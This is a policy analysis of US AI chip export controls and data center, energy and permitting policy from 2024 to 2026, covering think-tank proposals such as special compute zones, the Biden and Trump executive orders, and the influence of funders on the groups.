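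How much the years before 2030 matter depends on how AI will develop, which is disputed. Anthropic and many supporters of controls expect AI systems to do more and more of the work of building their successors, and think that whoever is ahead when this happens may stay ahead. In their view, a lead of 12 in 2027 could be decisive even if it later shrinks. Huang expects ordinary, gradual progress, which would make a temporary lead matter less and a lasting place in the Chinese market matter more. Rhodium thinks Washington will probably not commit fully to either policy, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation. In Rhodium's view, both policies first require closing the routes for smuggling and unregulated renting.

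## The domestic agenda of data centers, energy and permits

Export controls restrict where American chips may go but do not keep them in the United States. A company with 100,000 chips to install will put them wherever it can get electricity soonest, and by 2024 some American companies were considering sites in Brazil and the Persian Gulf. The Institute for Progress took up this problem in June 2024, eleven months before the government dropped the diffusion rule. It wanted the government to speed up power plant construction and permits for AI companies and to require better security from them in return.

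### Why the location of data centers matters

The Institute for Progress's *Compute in America* (2024) introduced a three-part series on how to build the next generation of AI data centers in the United States, run them on new kinds of energy and protect the models inside from theft. Tim Fist and Arnab Datta wrote the second and third parts.

The second part, from October 2024, argues that if companies train their most powerful models abroad, American officials have less say over how those models are developed and less chance of keeping dangerous capabilities from bad actors. Institute for Progress also argues that foreign sites are easier to steal from, because American intelligence agencies can do more to defend a data center at home. A chip that never leaves the country also needs no export licence, and BIS does not have to trace it in places like Malaysia.

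Locating data centers in the US provides only limited security on its own. A data center in Virginia can rent computing power to a Chinese customer, and a thief who copies a model's weights can run them anywhere. Building at home gives the government a chance to check customers and guard models, but someone still has to carry out those checks and protect the weights.

Fist and Datta expected the need for power to grow very fast. The computation that went into the largest models had risen about fivefold a year for 15 years. Developers could meet some of this growth without bigger data centers, by training for longer or by getting more out of each chip, but not much of it. A training run of more than about 14 months makes no sense, because a developer who started later, with better chips and software, would come out ahead. OpenAI's GPT-4 trained for 95 days, so there was room for a factor of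 4.4. Perfect use of every chip would add at most a factor of 2.5:

4.4 × 2.5 = 11

At fivefold growth a year, a factor of 11 is used up in 18 months, after which developers need bigger clusters. By 2030 the largest clusters would have about a million chips and draw 5 gigawatts (GW), as much as several nuclear reactors produce.

The same paper forecast that AI data centers worldwide could need more than 130 GW of extra power by 2030, while American generation would grow by only 30 GW, so the United States could host less than a quarter of the growth even if every new power plant served AI. The totals do not yet show a shift abroad, though the forecast period has years left. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put the American share of the world's high-performance AI computing at about 75% in 2025, but they consider that lead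 fragile.

Early in 2025, the third part of the series cited the diffusion rule as another reason to build data centers in the United States, since a company that built abroad risked a cap on its chip supply. The rule ended within months. Without the caps, a data center in the Gulf became a safer investment, so anyone who wanted the chips to stay in the United States had to rely more on faster construction at home. This made the domestic agenda more useful to the people who had proposed it, whatever their original reasons.

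### What holds up construction

AI companies care much more about how soon they get power than about what it costs. The Institute for Progress calculated a year's electricity for one H100 chip, which draws 700 watts at full load. It assumed 80% use, a quarter more for overheads such as cooling, and 9 cents per kilowatt-hour:

0.7 kW × 0.8 × 1.25 × 8,760 hours × $0.09 = $552

Building the data center cost about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years. Electricity adds only 5% to that, so a developer loses far more by leaving chips idle than by overpaying for power.

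Phillips-Robins and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center. A year's delay costs an American project about $550 million of the $10 billion it would be worth over its life. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, and losing the usual state tax breaks costs $338 million. They estimate that a large American project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, compared with 22 in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. With one more year of delay, the United States would fall from second to fifth place among the ten countries they studied. The estimates exclude the first permits for the land, the stage at which many American projects now fail.

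Connecting to the grid is often the first unexpected obstacle for data center developers. Developers in Oregon who were converting an old tile factory expected no trouble getting power. They decided to build their own power source after learning that the local utility would need to study its lines extensively. The wait is longer for new power plants, which the institute estimates face delays of about ten years in connecting to the grid.

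Some projects then need an environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before approving them. A private data center on private land may be exempt, but the law applies if the project uses federal land or federal money. The studies can take years, and opponents can then sue, arguing that the agency wasn't thorough enough. In *Compute in America*, a May 2025 talk named after the series, Datta gives the example of the Cardinal-Hickory transmission line, which took a decade to get approval.

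Such lines are the slowest part of the system. Companies added about 4,000 miles of them in 2013, but that has since dropped to around 500 miles a year. A new line takes ten years on average, and some take more than 20, partly because people who live along the route object.

A company that decides not to rely on the grid needs its own generators, which are also scarce. A gas plant can be ready in as little as three years if the buyer can get a turbine. The institute reported that GE Vernova, the largest manufacturer, had sold out beyond 2030. The evidence for this was thin (a social media post and interviews with two people in the industry), though the head of Siemens had also warned of shortages. Buyers of transformers and other electrical equipment faced backlogs of several years.

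Many companies chose gas anyway. Heatmap, an energy and climate news site, reported in late 2026 that developers had announced more than 150 GW of on-site gas plants for data centers. About 5 GW was running and another 16 GW was under construction. Fist and Datta had predicted that developers would generate their own power. The gap between the capacity announced and the capacity running or under construction is consistent with their warning about turbines.

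Cleaner sources that run around the clock were further off. The Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia opened seven years late and $17 billion over budget. The institute was more optimistic about advanced geothermal power, which pumps water through hot rock deep underground. A set of three wells yields about 10 megawatts, so 5 gigawatts would take 1,500 wells, far fewer than oil and gas companies had drilled in each of the major shale regions over the previous five years. But nobody had yet shown that the technology worked at that scale.

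### Special compute zones

Fist and Datta proposed that the government choose "special compute zones", regions where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 GW, about 50 times the size of the largest at the time. Good candidates were federal land, existing nuclear sites, places suited to geothermal power, and coal plants near retirement, which are already connected to the grid.

The president could do all of this without Congress. He would appoint an official to coordinate the agencies, which would then list suitable land. Much of the rest relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president intervene in the economy to secure supplies for national defense. One part of the act would allow him to make manufacturers fill data centers' orders for turbines and transformers before other orders. Another part allows the government to lend money "without regard to the limitations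 of existing law", which Fist and Datta thought might let agencies shorten or skip environmental reviews.

Parts of the plan were aggressive. Agencies could keep environmental studies of classified projects secret, which would make it harder for opponents to sue. The defense secretary could exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act. The Defense Production Act might let the federal government override local zoning. The act defines national defense to include energy production, which helps the legal case. But projects under the act had previously gone through NEPA review, and a court might have required them to continue doing so.

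A milder proposal was to add categorical exclusions, which exempt work from a full NEPA review if that kind of work rarely does much harm. They can cut review time from years to weeks. Over 99.5% of federal highway projects used them in 2022. The Energy Department could, for example, exclude the design work for a small nuclear reactor. The developer could then draw on a federal loan early, instead of risking hundreds of millions of dollars before the review ends. Laws such as the Clean Water Act would still apply.

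In exchange for this help, AI companies would have to protect their models against the best state-backed hackers. Fist and Datta thought no developer would do this alone, because whoever slows down for security falls behind. If the quickest way to get power came with security rules, the leading companies would all take on the burden. The rules would start from existing standards, such as the top level of the Pentagon's certification for contractors. Fist and Datta admitted these standards would not be enough, so they also wanted intelligence agencies to help screen staff and test the data centers' defenses by attacking them.

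The bargain works only if companies cannot get power quickly another way. OpenAI switched on the first phase of its data center in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. A company that can build that fast has little reason to accept security rules in return for a faster permit.

### The institute's advice to the new administration

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public for ideas for an AI Action Plan. The Institute for Progress (2025) replied on 15 March with proposals in six areas:

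1. Data centers and the energy for them
2. American open source AI
3. Research to make AI systems more reliable and secure
4. Government tests of models for national security risks
5. Recruitment of leading AI researchers
6. Export controls and their enforcement

The first section repeats the plan for special compute zones, including its security conditions. The third adds a very high-security pilot data center and a prize for tamper-resistant chip enclosures.

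The institute probably wasn't retreating from the fight over chips when it listed data centers first and export controls last, because it sent its reply two months before BIS abandoned the diffusion rule and a month before the administration tightened controls on the H20. It also addressed export controls under research, where it recommended security features that could help track chips. Putting construction first may have been tactful toward an administration that wanted to build, but the institute had already been working on the subject for nine months.

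### Two presidents, two orders

Biden had signed an order on AI infrastructure on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. The White House's *AI Assessment* (2025), released the same day, warned that the United States would have trouble keeping its lead in frontier models unless it solved its problems with power and permits. The order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), directed the Defense and Energy Departments to each look for at least three sites to lease to AI companies. Construction was to begin by January 2026, and the data centers were to run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

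Biden's terms required companies to pay all the costs and buy enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour. Companies also had to follow government standards for protecting buildings, equipment and model weights, report who had invested in the project, and sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to allow research on the risks of their models.

Fist and Datta welcomed the order but saw three problems with it. Building on federal land automatically triggers a NEPA review, so the sites Biden offered came with the delay companies most wanted to avoid. The clean power rule allowed little use of gas, which Fist and Datta considered unavoidable in the near term. They also thought the security requirements were too weak. Ben Della Rocca, a former White House official who had helped write the order, joined them for ChinaTalk's *Energy*, an interview about possible solutions.

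Trump's order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025, the day Trump published the AI Action Plan. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) said he revoked it because it would have burdened data centers on federal land with diversity and climate requirements, but did not mention its security requirements.

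| | Institute's plan, early 2025 | Biden's order, January 2025 | Trump's order, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Zones for 5 GW clusters, partly on federal land | At least six Defense and Energy sites, if possible | Interior, Energy and military sites |
| Power | All sources, with gas in the near term | New clean power | Gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other steady sources |
| NEPA review | More exclusions, plus defense exemptions | No comprehensive plan, in the institute's view | More exclusions, and less review of projects with federal aid |
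| Money | Federal loans for new energy technology | Companies pay all costs | Loans, grants and tax incentives |
| Priority for turbine orders | Yes | No | No |
| Security of AI models | Strict standards as a condition | Government standards and model evaluations as a condition | No condition |

Trump's order is close to what the institute had asked for on land, gas and categorical exclusions. It also presumes that federal aid does not trigger NEPA review if it covers less than half of a project's cost. But the order creates no special zones for the largest clusters. It applies to any data center that adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, while the institute's minimum was 5 gigawatts.

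Trump's order dropped Biden's security conditions, which Fist and Datta had found too weak, and did not replace them. It lets a project qualify if it "protects national security" and keeps leases on military bases subject to the bases' own security needs, but it does not require developers to protect their models. The administration thus adopted the half of the bargain that companies wanted, giving away help it could have traded for security.

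The overlap does not prove that the institute persuaded anyone, because the AI companies wanted much the same. In its own 2025 report, Anthropic asked for faster permits and the option of building on federal land, and pointed out that the president could do this without new laws.

### Federal land and the permitting bill

The day after Trump's order, the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) named four sites for data centers, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. A year later, the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) chose Amentum to develop the South Carolina site, though the company had won only the right to negotiate a lease. The NNSA (2026) announcement describes a 1 GW data center with about 2 GW of its own power, from gas at first and later from nuclear reactors. Under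 Biden's timetable, companies would have started building on federal sites half a year before Amentum was chosen.

Bazilian and Owens (2026) note in *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test* that a developer with a federal site still has to get through environmental review and find power, a grid connection and money. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) assessed 17 Energy Department sites, along with a few private sites and retired plants, and found only moderate potential at most of them. According to Heatmap, fewer than 1% of the data centers that companies were planning in late 2026 were to be on federal land. Building on federal land is a recurring idea in the institute's plan and both orders, but it has so far had little effect on where companies build.

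Washington did start asking for money, though not security, in return for its help. Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026) describes a policy of faster permits for companies that pay for their own power and for grid improvements. The policy first rested on voluntary pledges, but on 1 December 2026 Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would write it into law. The House vote was 249 to 176, according to Williams's *House Passes Permitting Bill With Support From 46 Democrats* (2026). The White House celebrated the result in *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026) as the bill went to Trump.

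The bill goes further than an executive order can. It would require utilities and grid operators to plan and build a much larger transmission network. It would also narrow NEPA reviews, set deadlines for lawsuits and limit states' power to block gas pipelines. Data centers would have to pay in advance for the grid improvements they need, so that other customers do not have to pay for them if a project fails. They would also have to report their energy use to the government.

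Heatmap cites a Rhodium Group estimate that these rules could double data centers' energy costs and raise the total cost of a project by 10%. In the Carnegie model, doubling the price of electricity hurts a project about as much as a delay of nine or ten months, so developers would still benefit if the bill got a data center onto the grid a year sooner.

### Whether the groups changed the subject

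The dates of the main publications do not fit the explanation that policy groups turned to data centers, energy and permits because they had lost the argument about exports. A group in that position did have good reason to make the change, since the White House agreed with it on the domestic agenda.

The clearest case is *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* (2025), a collection of proposals from the Institute for Progress, the Foundation for American Innovation and two other groups. Its chapters include rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* and Tao Burga's proposal for conditional export controls. The Washington Examiner discussed the collection in *A Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook for the US* on 9 May 2025, four days before BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule.

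| Date | Group | Work | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Institute for Progress | Overview of its series | Building |
| 2024 | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Paper on location verification | Chip controls |
| October 2024 | Institute for Progress | Second part of the series | Building |
| Early 2025 | Institute for Progress | Third part of the series | Building |
| March 2025 | Institute for Progress | Advice to the administration | Both |
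| By 9 May 2025 | Foundation for American Innovation and others | Joint playbook | Both |
| 13 May 2025 | RAND | Comments on Energy Department land | Building |
| 28 May 2025 | Institute for Security and Technology | Start of its enforcement project | Chip controls |
| July 2025 | CNAS | Report on computing power worldwide | Both |
| August 2025 | RAND | Proposal to rent chips to China, not sell them | Chip controls |
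| October 2025 | Institute for Progress | Report on the B30A | Chip controls |
| December 2025 | Institute for Progress | Report on the H200 | Chip controls |
| March 2026 | RAND | Assessment of data center sites | Building |

Six of the seven works on this list from 13 May 2025 or earlier deal with building, but only two of the six later ones do. The Institute for Progress contributed to five of the earlier works, all about building, though two also cover chip controls. The two later works it contributed to are both about chip sales to China. If the reversal changed the institute's priorities at all, it probably pushed them toward exports. The list leaves out short articles and private meetings, so the staff may have changed how they divided their time in ways it doesn't show.

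The third part of the series has no exact date, but it was out by 4 March 2025, when Frazier, Fist and colleagues (2025) discussed the finished series on a Lawfare podcast. That was more than two months before the US government dropped the diffusion rule.

RAND did more work on building data centers after May 2025 than the institute, but it had started earlier. RAND's *Locating AI Data Centers on DOE Land* (2025), a response to a request from the Energy Department, came out the day BIS gave up the rule, so it must have been written beforehand. Gifts from philanthropic supporters paid for part of it. CNAS comes closest to a change of subject. Its July report (CNAS 2025) adds slow American permitting to chip diplomacy and smuggling, though most of its recommendations concern diplomacy.

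The Foundation for American Innovation is a useful comparison because Open Philanthropy had already given its AI work an exit grant in July 2024, so any move into data centers was not meant to please that funder. The foundation regularly works on energy and infrastructure, and its supporters have included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several energy companies. It also lists Coefficient Giving as a past or present supporter, without dates. The foundation generally takes no positions as an institution, so the playbook does not commit the foundation's staff to supporting special compute zones.

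Other grantees did not address data centers, energy or permits in their main work on chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy moved from location verification to remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology had a grant for export enforcement, which would not have covered a plan for power plants. Both kept working on export controls after the reversal, when changing subjects would have been easiest.

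### Speed, public money and the AI race

Open Philanthropy's AI programme grew out of a worry that developers might build dangerous systems before anyone knew how to control them, so it may seem odd that Open Philanthropy also funded an institute that wanted more computing power sooner. The institute's grants came from the innovation policy programme, which had different aims. That partly explains the funding, but the objection applies whichever programme made the grants.

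Fist and Datta would answer that they want to change where companies build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say explicitly that they want democracies to gain ground relative to other countries, not a faster buildout overall. Whether faster permits can change the location without speeding up the overall buildout depends on what is in short supply. If chips are scarce, faster permits in Texas bring chips there that would otherwise have gone to the Gulf, and the world total stays the same. If power is scarce, faster permits let companies run chips that would otherwise have sat in a warehouse, and the race speeds up.

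Faster building at home moves some computing power to the United States and adds some to the world's total. Chip production was so tight in 2025 that the institute modeled a world in which factories could not increase output. But a Wall Street analyst told the Carnegie researchers that "power rules everything right now", and few countries can build as fast as the United States. If American projects slowed down, some chips would probably have to wait for data centers that could run them. The security conditions were the best reason to think the added computing power was worth the risk, but Trump's order left them out.

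The second objection is that AI companies do not need help. America's largest technology companies were on course to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. In *Restrict Data Centers on Federal Land*, the AI Now Institute sees little justification for giving public land to private technology firms when the public benefit is unclear. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want faster construction but also oppose subsidies, because they think governments should not spend scarce money on such a lucrative industry.

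The institute wanted federal loans mainly for new kinds of power plant, which private lenders avoid because nobody knows what the first few will cost. Its example is NuScale, which had an approved design for a small reactor but raised its price by half as costs grew. NuScale's customers in Utah withdrew, and the project was canceled. The gap in the market is real, but the institute's own figures suggest that AI companies could fill it. If electricity is only about 5% of the cost of a data center, they can afford to pay extra for it and to invest in new plants. Microsoft agreed to pay above the market price for 20 years to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, and Amazon put $500 million into the reactor company X-energy. The case for faster permits is stronger than the case for loans, since companies cannot buy permits.

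### Opposition to data centers in 2026

By late 2026 the main obstacle was local opposition, which the federal agenda hardly addressed. Developers had canceled more than 100 data center projects that year after significant local resistance, according to Heatmap's data. The projects represented more than $260 billion of planned investment. Most canceled projects fail because a town, county or state refuses a permit, and a NEPA exclusion does not help a developer who has been refused one.

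Fist and Datta knew that communities often fight new power lines. They recommended using federal land partly because local governments have less control over it, and the administration has used it to bypass them. In the summer of 2026, officials in Boulder City, Nevada, blocked a data center. The federal Bureau of Land Management then tried to let the developer build on federal land next to the town. In McCracken County, Kentucky, local officials supported a data center on federal land but lost the leverage to negotiate strong community benefits. Bypassing local governments may get a few projects built, but it also gives opponents elsewhere a reason to distrust later ones.

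The backlash also threatened the permitting bill. Within hours of the bill's release, opponents were planning to link it to data centers, according to a leaked transcript that Heatmap cites, and the environmental law group Earthjustice warned that it would "fast-track the dirty data center buildout". CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026) reports that support for the bill did not follow the usual party lines. Supporters replied that data centers would finally have to pay for the grid improvements they need, and that wind and solar farms need new power lines as much as AI does. Earthjustice, despite its warning, strongly supported the section on transmission.

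That answers the complaint about electricity bills, but not the objections to noise, water use or the confidentiality agreements that developers sign with local officials. The bill also does not change local zoning, so states and counties can keep refusing data centers or ban them outright.

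## Access to officials and pressure on the groups

The Institute for Progress and the White House largely agreed on permits, but the policy groups had to persuade officials who often disagreed with them about chip exports. The number of officials with a say in export decisions also shrank during 2025.

### Who decided chip policy

Under Biden, a group could take its case to several offices. The National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff, coordinated four departments that could block one another's proposals. For example, The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that before the 2023 rule, the Commerce Department wanted to let Nvidia sell China a chip about as good as the A800, but the other three departments and the White House rejected the idea. The account is based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials.

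The second Trump administration dismantled much of this system. In April 2025 Trump fired David Feith, whom he had appointed as the NSC's senior director for technology only months earlier, after meeting the far-right activist Laura Loomer. The administration later closed Feith's directorate, and in July the State Department closed an office that had helped coordinate chip and AI policy. BIS lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on export policy and licences. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, had limited access to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and other officials drafted the controls on chip design software without BIS staff.

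The loss of expertise might have created demand for outside advice. But formal comments, like the one the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy sent BIS on the diffusion rule, now went to an agency with less say over its own rules.

Decisions moved to a few people, above all Lutnick and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser. Sacks wanted American chips to be used around the world. He agreed at first that the best ones should not go to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*, but feared that strict limits on sales to other countries would let Huawei take those markets. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, says he was later instrumental in the deal that let Nvidia and AMD sell chips to China.

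Lutnick and Sacks disagreed about how many advanced chips China could make. According to The Wire China, Lutnick told lawmakers in June 2025 that China would make only about 200,000 that year, far fewer than it needed. In August Sacks criticised Biden's rules for assuming that China could not make enough chips to export. Lutnick's figure supports the Institute for Progress's view that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short run. His department licensed the H20 anyway, so a group could agree with an official on the facts and still not get the policy it wanted.

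Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had direct access to President Trump, which no policy group is known to have had. When Trump called the H20 "obsolete" in August 2025, two analysts recognised language from Nvidia's private talking points.

By June 2026 the people in charge had changed again. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Sacks had moved to a presidential advisory council and that Sriram Krishnan, another White House AI adviser, was about to leave. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council carried on their work. Lutnick had gained influence by imposing export controls on Anthropic. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had become a contact for companies with security concerns. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury was too involved.

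These disputes were about AI models, so they are weak evidence of what Bessent thought about selling chips. But they did show groups that some senior officials would listen to warnings about AI. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to Bessent's concern about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial sector. A group that Sacks regarded as alarmist might have had a better chance of being heard by Wiles or Bessent.

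### Letters, briefings and allies

Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to the administration in April 2025 asking it to restrict the H20, and the Commerce Department did so within days. The group mentioned its letter in a press release on the decision, MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Decision to Restrict H20s*. But a licensing requirement normally takes longer than a few days to prepare, so the letter probably came too late to cause the decision.

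When the administration reversed the decision in July, the group assembled a broader coalition. Twenty people signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions* (2025), including Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation. The other signatories included Feith, Trump's former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger, Oren Cass of the conservative think tank American Compass, and staff of the Hudson Institute and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Michael Brown of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which more often criticizes such controls, also signed.

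The letter argues that the H20 outperforms the H100 at inference, that producing it takes components and factory capacity American buyers need, and that China's army would use the resulting models. It did not change the decision, and BIS approved H20 licences the next month. But its signatories made it hard for officials to dismiss it as the work of one foundation's grantees.

The Foundation for American Innovation was a useful ally because Republicans already knew it. In April 2025 it was also launching a six-week fellowship on conservative AI policy for Washington staff, according to Scene Wiki's *Foundation for American Innovation*.

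Private briefings are harder to trace. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, telling an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls". Matheny had an interest in telling his staff that their work mattered, but BIS did issue new controls that month. Nothing as specific has come out about a briefing in 2025 or 2026.

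### People who moved in and out of government

| Person | Before | In government | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Head of CSET | Biden White House, from 2021 | Chief executive of RAND |
| Saif Khan | CSET | NSC and Commerce Department under Biden | Institute for Progress, by October 2025 |
| David Feith | State Department | NSC, until April 2025 | Hudson Institute |
| Dean Ball | Mercatus Center and Foundation for American Innovation | White House science office, April to August 2025 | Foundation for American Innovation, then OpenAI from July 2026 |

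Under Biden, the groups gained their greatest influence through staff who joined the administration. Khan, Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra went there from CSET. At CSET, Khan, Buchanan and Chhabra had co-written reports calling for tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment. In government, they helped turn those ideas into the October 2022 export controls. This route closed in January 2025, when Trump took office.

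Khan then returned to a think tank, the Institute for Progress. The institute's *Saif Khan* lists posts as an NSC director, an adviser to the House committee on China and counselor to the commerce secretary. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Saif Khan; Senior Advisor to the Secretary for Critical and Emerging Technologies* gives a slightly different title for the last post. He and three others wrote the institute's reports on the B30A and the H200. Few people knew better how BIS sets its thresholds, but a Trump official could also see him as a Biden appointee defending his own policy. Khan told The Wire China that unlimited sales of a weakened B300 would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

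The Federation of American Scientists' *Dean Ball* describes Ball as a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and a nonresident fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. He joined the White House science office in mid-April 2025, helped write Trump's AI Action Plan and announced his departure on 11 August, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*. He returned to the foundation the same day. He was due to start at OpenAI on 6 July 2026, leading a new policy team, according to Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?* WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Hires Former Trump Adviser Dean Ball For AI Role* (2026) adds that he would keep a nonresident post at the foundation.

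Ball gave the foundation a connection to the White House, but he disagreed with the coalition's main argument. He told The Wire China that the military case for chip controls was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and that their real purpose was economic competition. Two weeks before Ball came back, his colleague Hammond had signed a letter making the military case. Both could work at the foundation because it takes no institutional position. It would be a mistake to count Ball's months in government as access for the critics of chip sales.

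The Horizon Institute for Public Service works on a larger scale. A federal law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people they lend to the government. According to the Washington Examiner, Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republican offices in Congress, six with Democratic ones, and others in the White House and the Commerce and Defense Departments. One fellow at BIS studied whether export controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology, then received an offer to stay in government.

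Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, sees a conflict of interest when fellows work on policies in which their funder has a stake. Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, has many donors and lets hosts direct the fellows' work. A person close to the institute told the newspaper that some fellows are sceptical of export controls. Horizon's reply addresses the suspicion that it gives fellows orders, but a funder can still expect the government to pay more attention to AI risk simply because it employs more people who have studied it.

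### The attacks on effective altruism

Critics on the left attacked these groups before Trump's officials did. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused think tanks tied to effective altruism of using their access to Biden's White House to promote a hawkish policy on China. Less than two years later, Sacks accused the same movement of weakening America's position against China.

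In November 2025 Sacks argued that Americans distrust AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" has taught them to. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the charge to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. She had mapped hundreds of organisations and estimated that a few donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest, had spent over $1 billion on existential risk from AI. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

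Open Philanthropy answered that it supports nonpartisan work on risks that leaders of both parties recognise, and that it also values AI's benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, objected more specifically that most people who fear AI worry about cheating, bias and jobs, not the dangers these donors emphasise. Weiss-Blatt is right that much of the money comes from a few people, but a poll comparing two very different countries cannot show that the money changed anyone's mind.

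The administration took up the attacks in September 2026, after several leaders of AI companies called for slower development. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its under secretary Emil Michael called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian", and Trump told Huang that the idea of AI taking over was a hoax. According to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), the administration argues that the United States could lose the race to China if it regulates AI out of fear of a catastrophe. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also complained that the movement used "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

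Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, suggests another motive, which is that an AI slowdown could also hurt a stock market that depends on AI shares. In this account, opponents of regulation attack effective altruism to discredit a much wider public concern about AI. The campaign did not visibly reduce that concern, as 63% of Americans in a *Politico* poll said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

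The officials' argument about China does not apply to chip exports, because a ban on selling the H200 slows Chinese developers, whereas a safety rule might slow American ones. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 essay from Astral Codex Ten, argues that safety rules would affect the race too little to matter, and criticises Nvidia for lobbying to sell its advanced chips to China. Sacks could reply that he opposes both safety rules and broad export controls because they would shrink the market for American technology. That position is coherent, but it implies that the groups are wrong about how to stay ahead of China, not that they don't care about doing so.

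### Lost posts and contracts

There is no public case of a policy group losing a meeting, a post or a contract because Open Philanthropy funded it. The nearest case involved ties to a company. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, but replaced him almost at once. The White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The department only thanked Burns and said it had decided on someone else, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

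Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, left within a few months. In August Representative Ro Khanna asked the department about reports that the White House had forced out both men (Khanna (2026), in *Khanna Letter to Commerce on CAISI*). If those reports are right, the job was precarious even for someone who had never worked at Anthropic. Still, the Burns case would worry grantees, because the couple behind Good Ventures invested early in Anthropic. An official who regards the company and the foundation as one network may not care which of them paid a candidate.

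Open Philanthropy gave RAND $2.5 million in May 2025 to spend at Matheny's discretion, partly on a new center for research on China (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*). RAND's government work continued. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered a RAND study, worth up to $950,000, of space-based missile interceptors (HigherGov's *Delivery Order FA701426F0029*). One order is little evidence of RAND's total income from the government, and this one came before the Defense Department's attacks. Lost meetings would be harder to detect than lost contracts, because a group that an official stops inviting may never learn why.

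Support for strict controls on China may have been a greater liability in 2025 than a foundation grant. Feith lost his NSC post that spring. Later in the year Trump withdrew the nomination of Landon Heid, another China hawk, for the Commerce Department job that oversees export controls. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told Freifeld of Reuters that the withdrawal was "very concerning". Neither Feith nor Heid is known to have had a problem over foundation money, and the administration's reasons may have been unrelated to chips.

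### Nvidia and its critics

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in autumn 2025 that many think tank staff were afraid to publish work against Nvidia's interests. They had heard rumors that the company tried to get critics fired and encouraged hostile press coverage. Adler also heard that AI companies disagreed with Nvidia on policy but kept quiet because they needed its chips. He based the account on conversations with a wide range of sources and on details already online. He described a pattern of fear, "justified or not", and wrote that there was "no smoking gun of wrongdoing". A forum post that circulated his account, *Steven Adler reports that NVIDIA is attempting to stifle ...*, has a title that goes further than his evidence.

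The Wire China reported milder behavior, on firmer evidence. Five people said that in private meetings Nvidia's representatives dismissed supporters of export controls as dumb or uninformed. In March 2025 Hammond published a report on chip smuggling that criticised the company, and within an hour Nvidia asked him for a meeting. He says its staff told him there was no evidence of diversion, and he accused them of trying to "poison the well". Asking a critic for a meeting is ordinary lobbying, and Hammond later signed the July letter.

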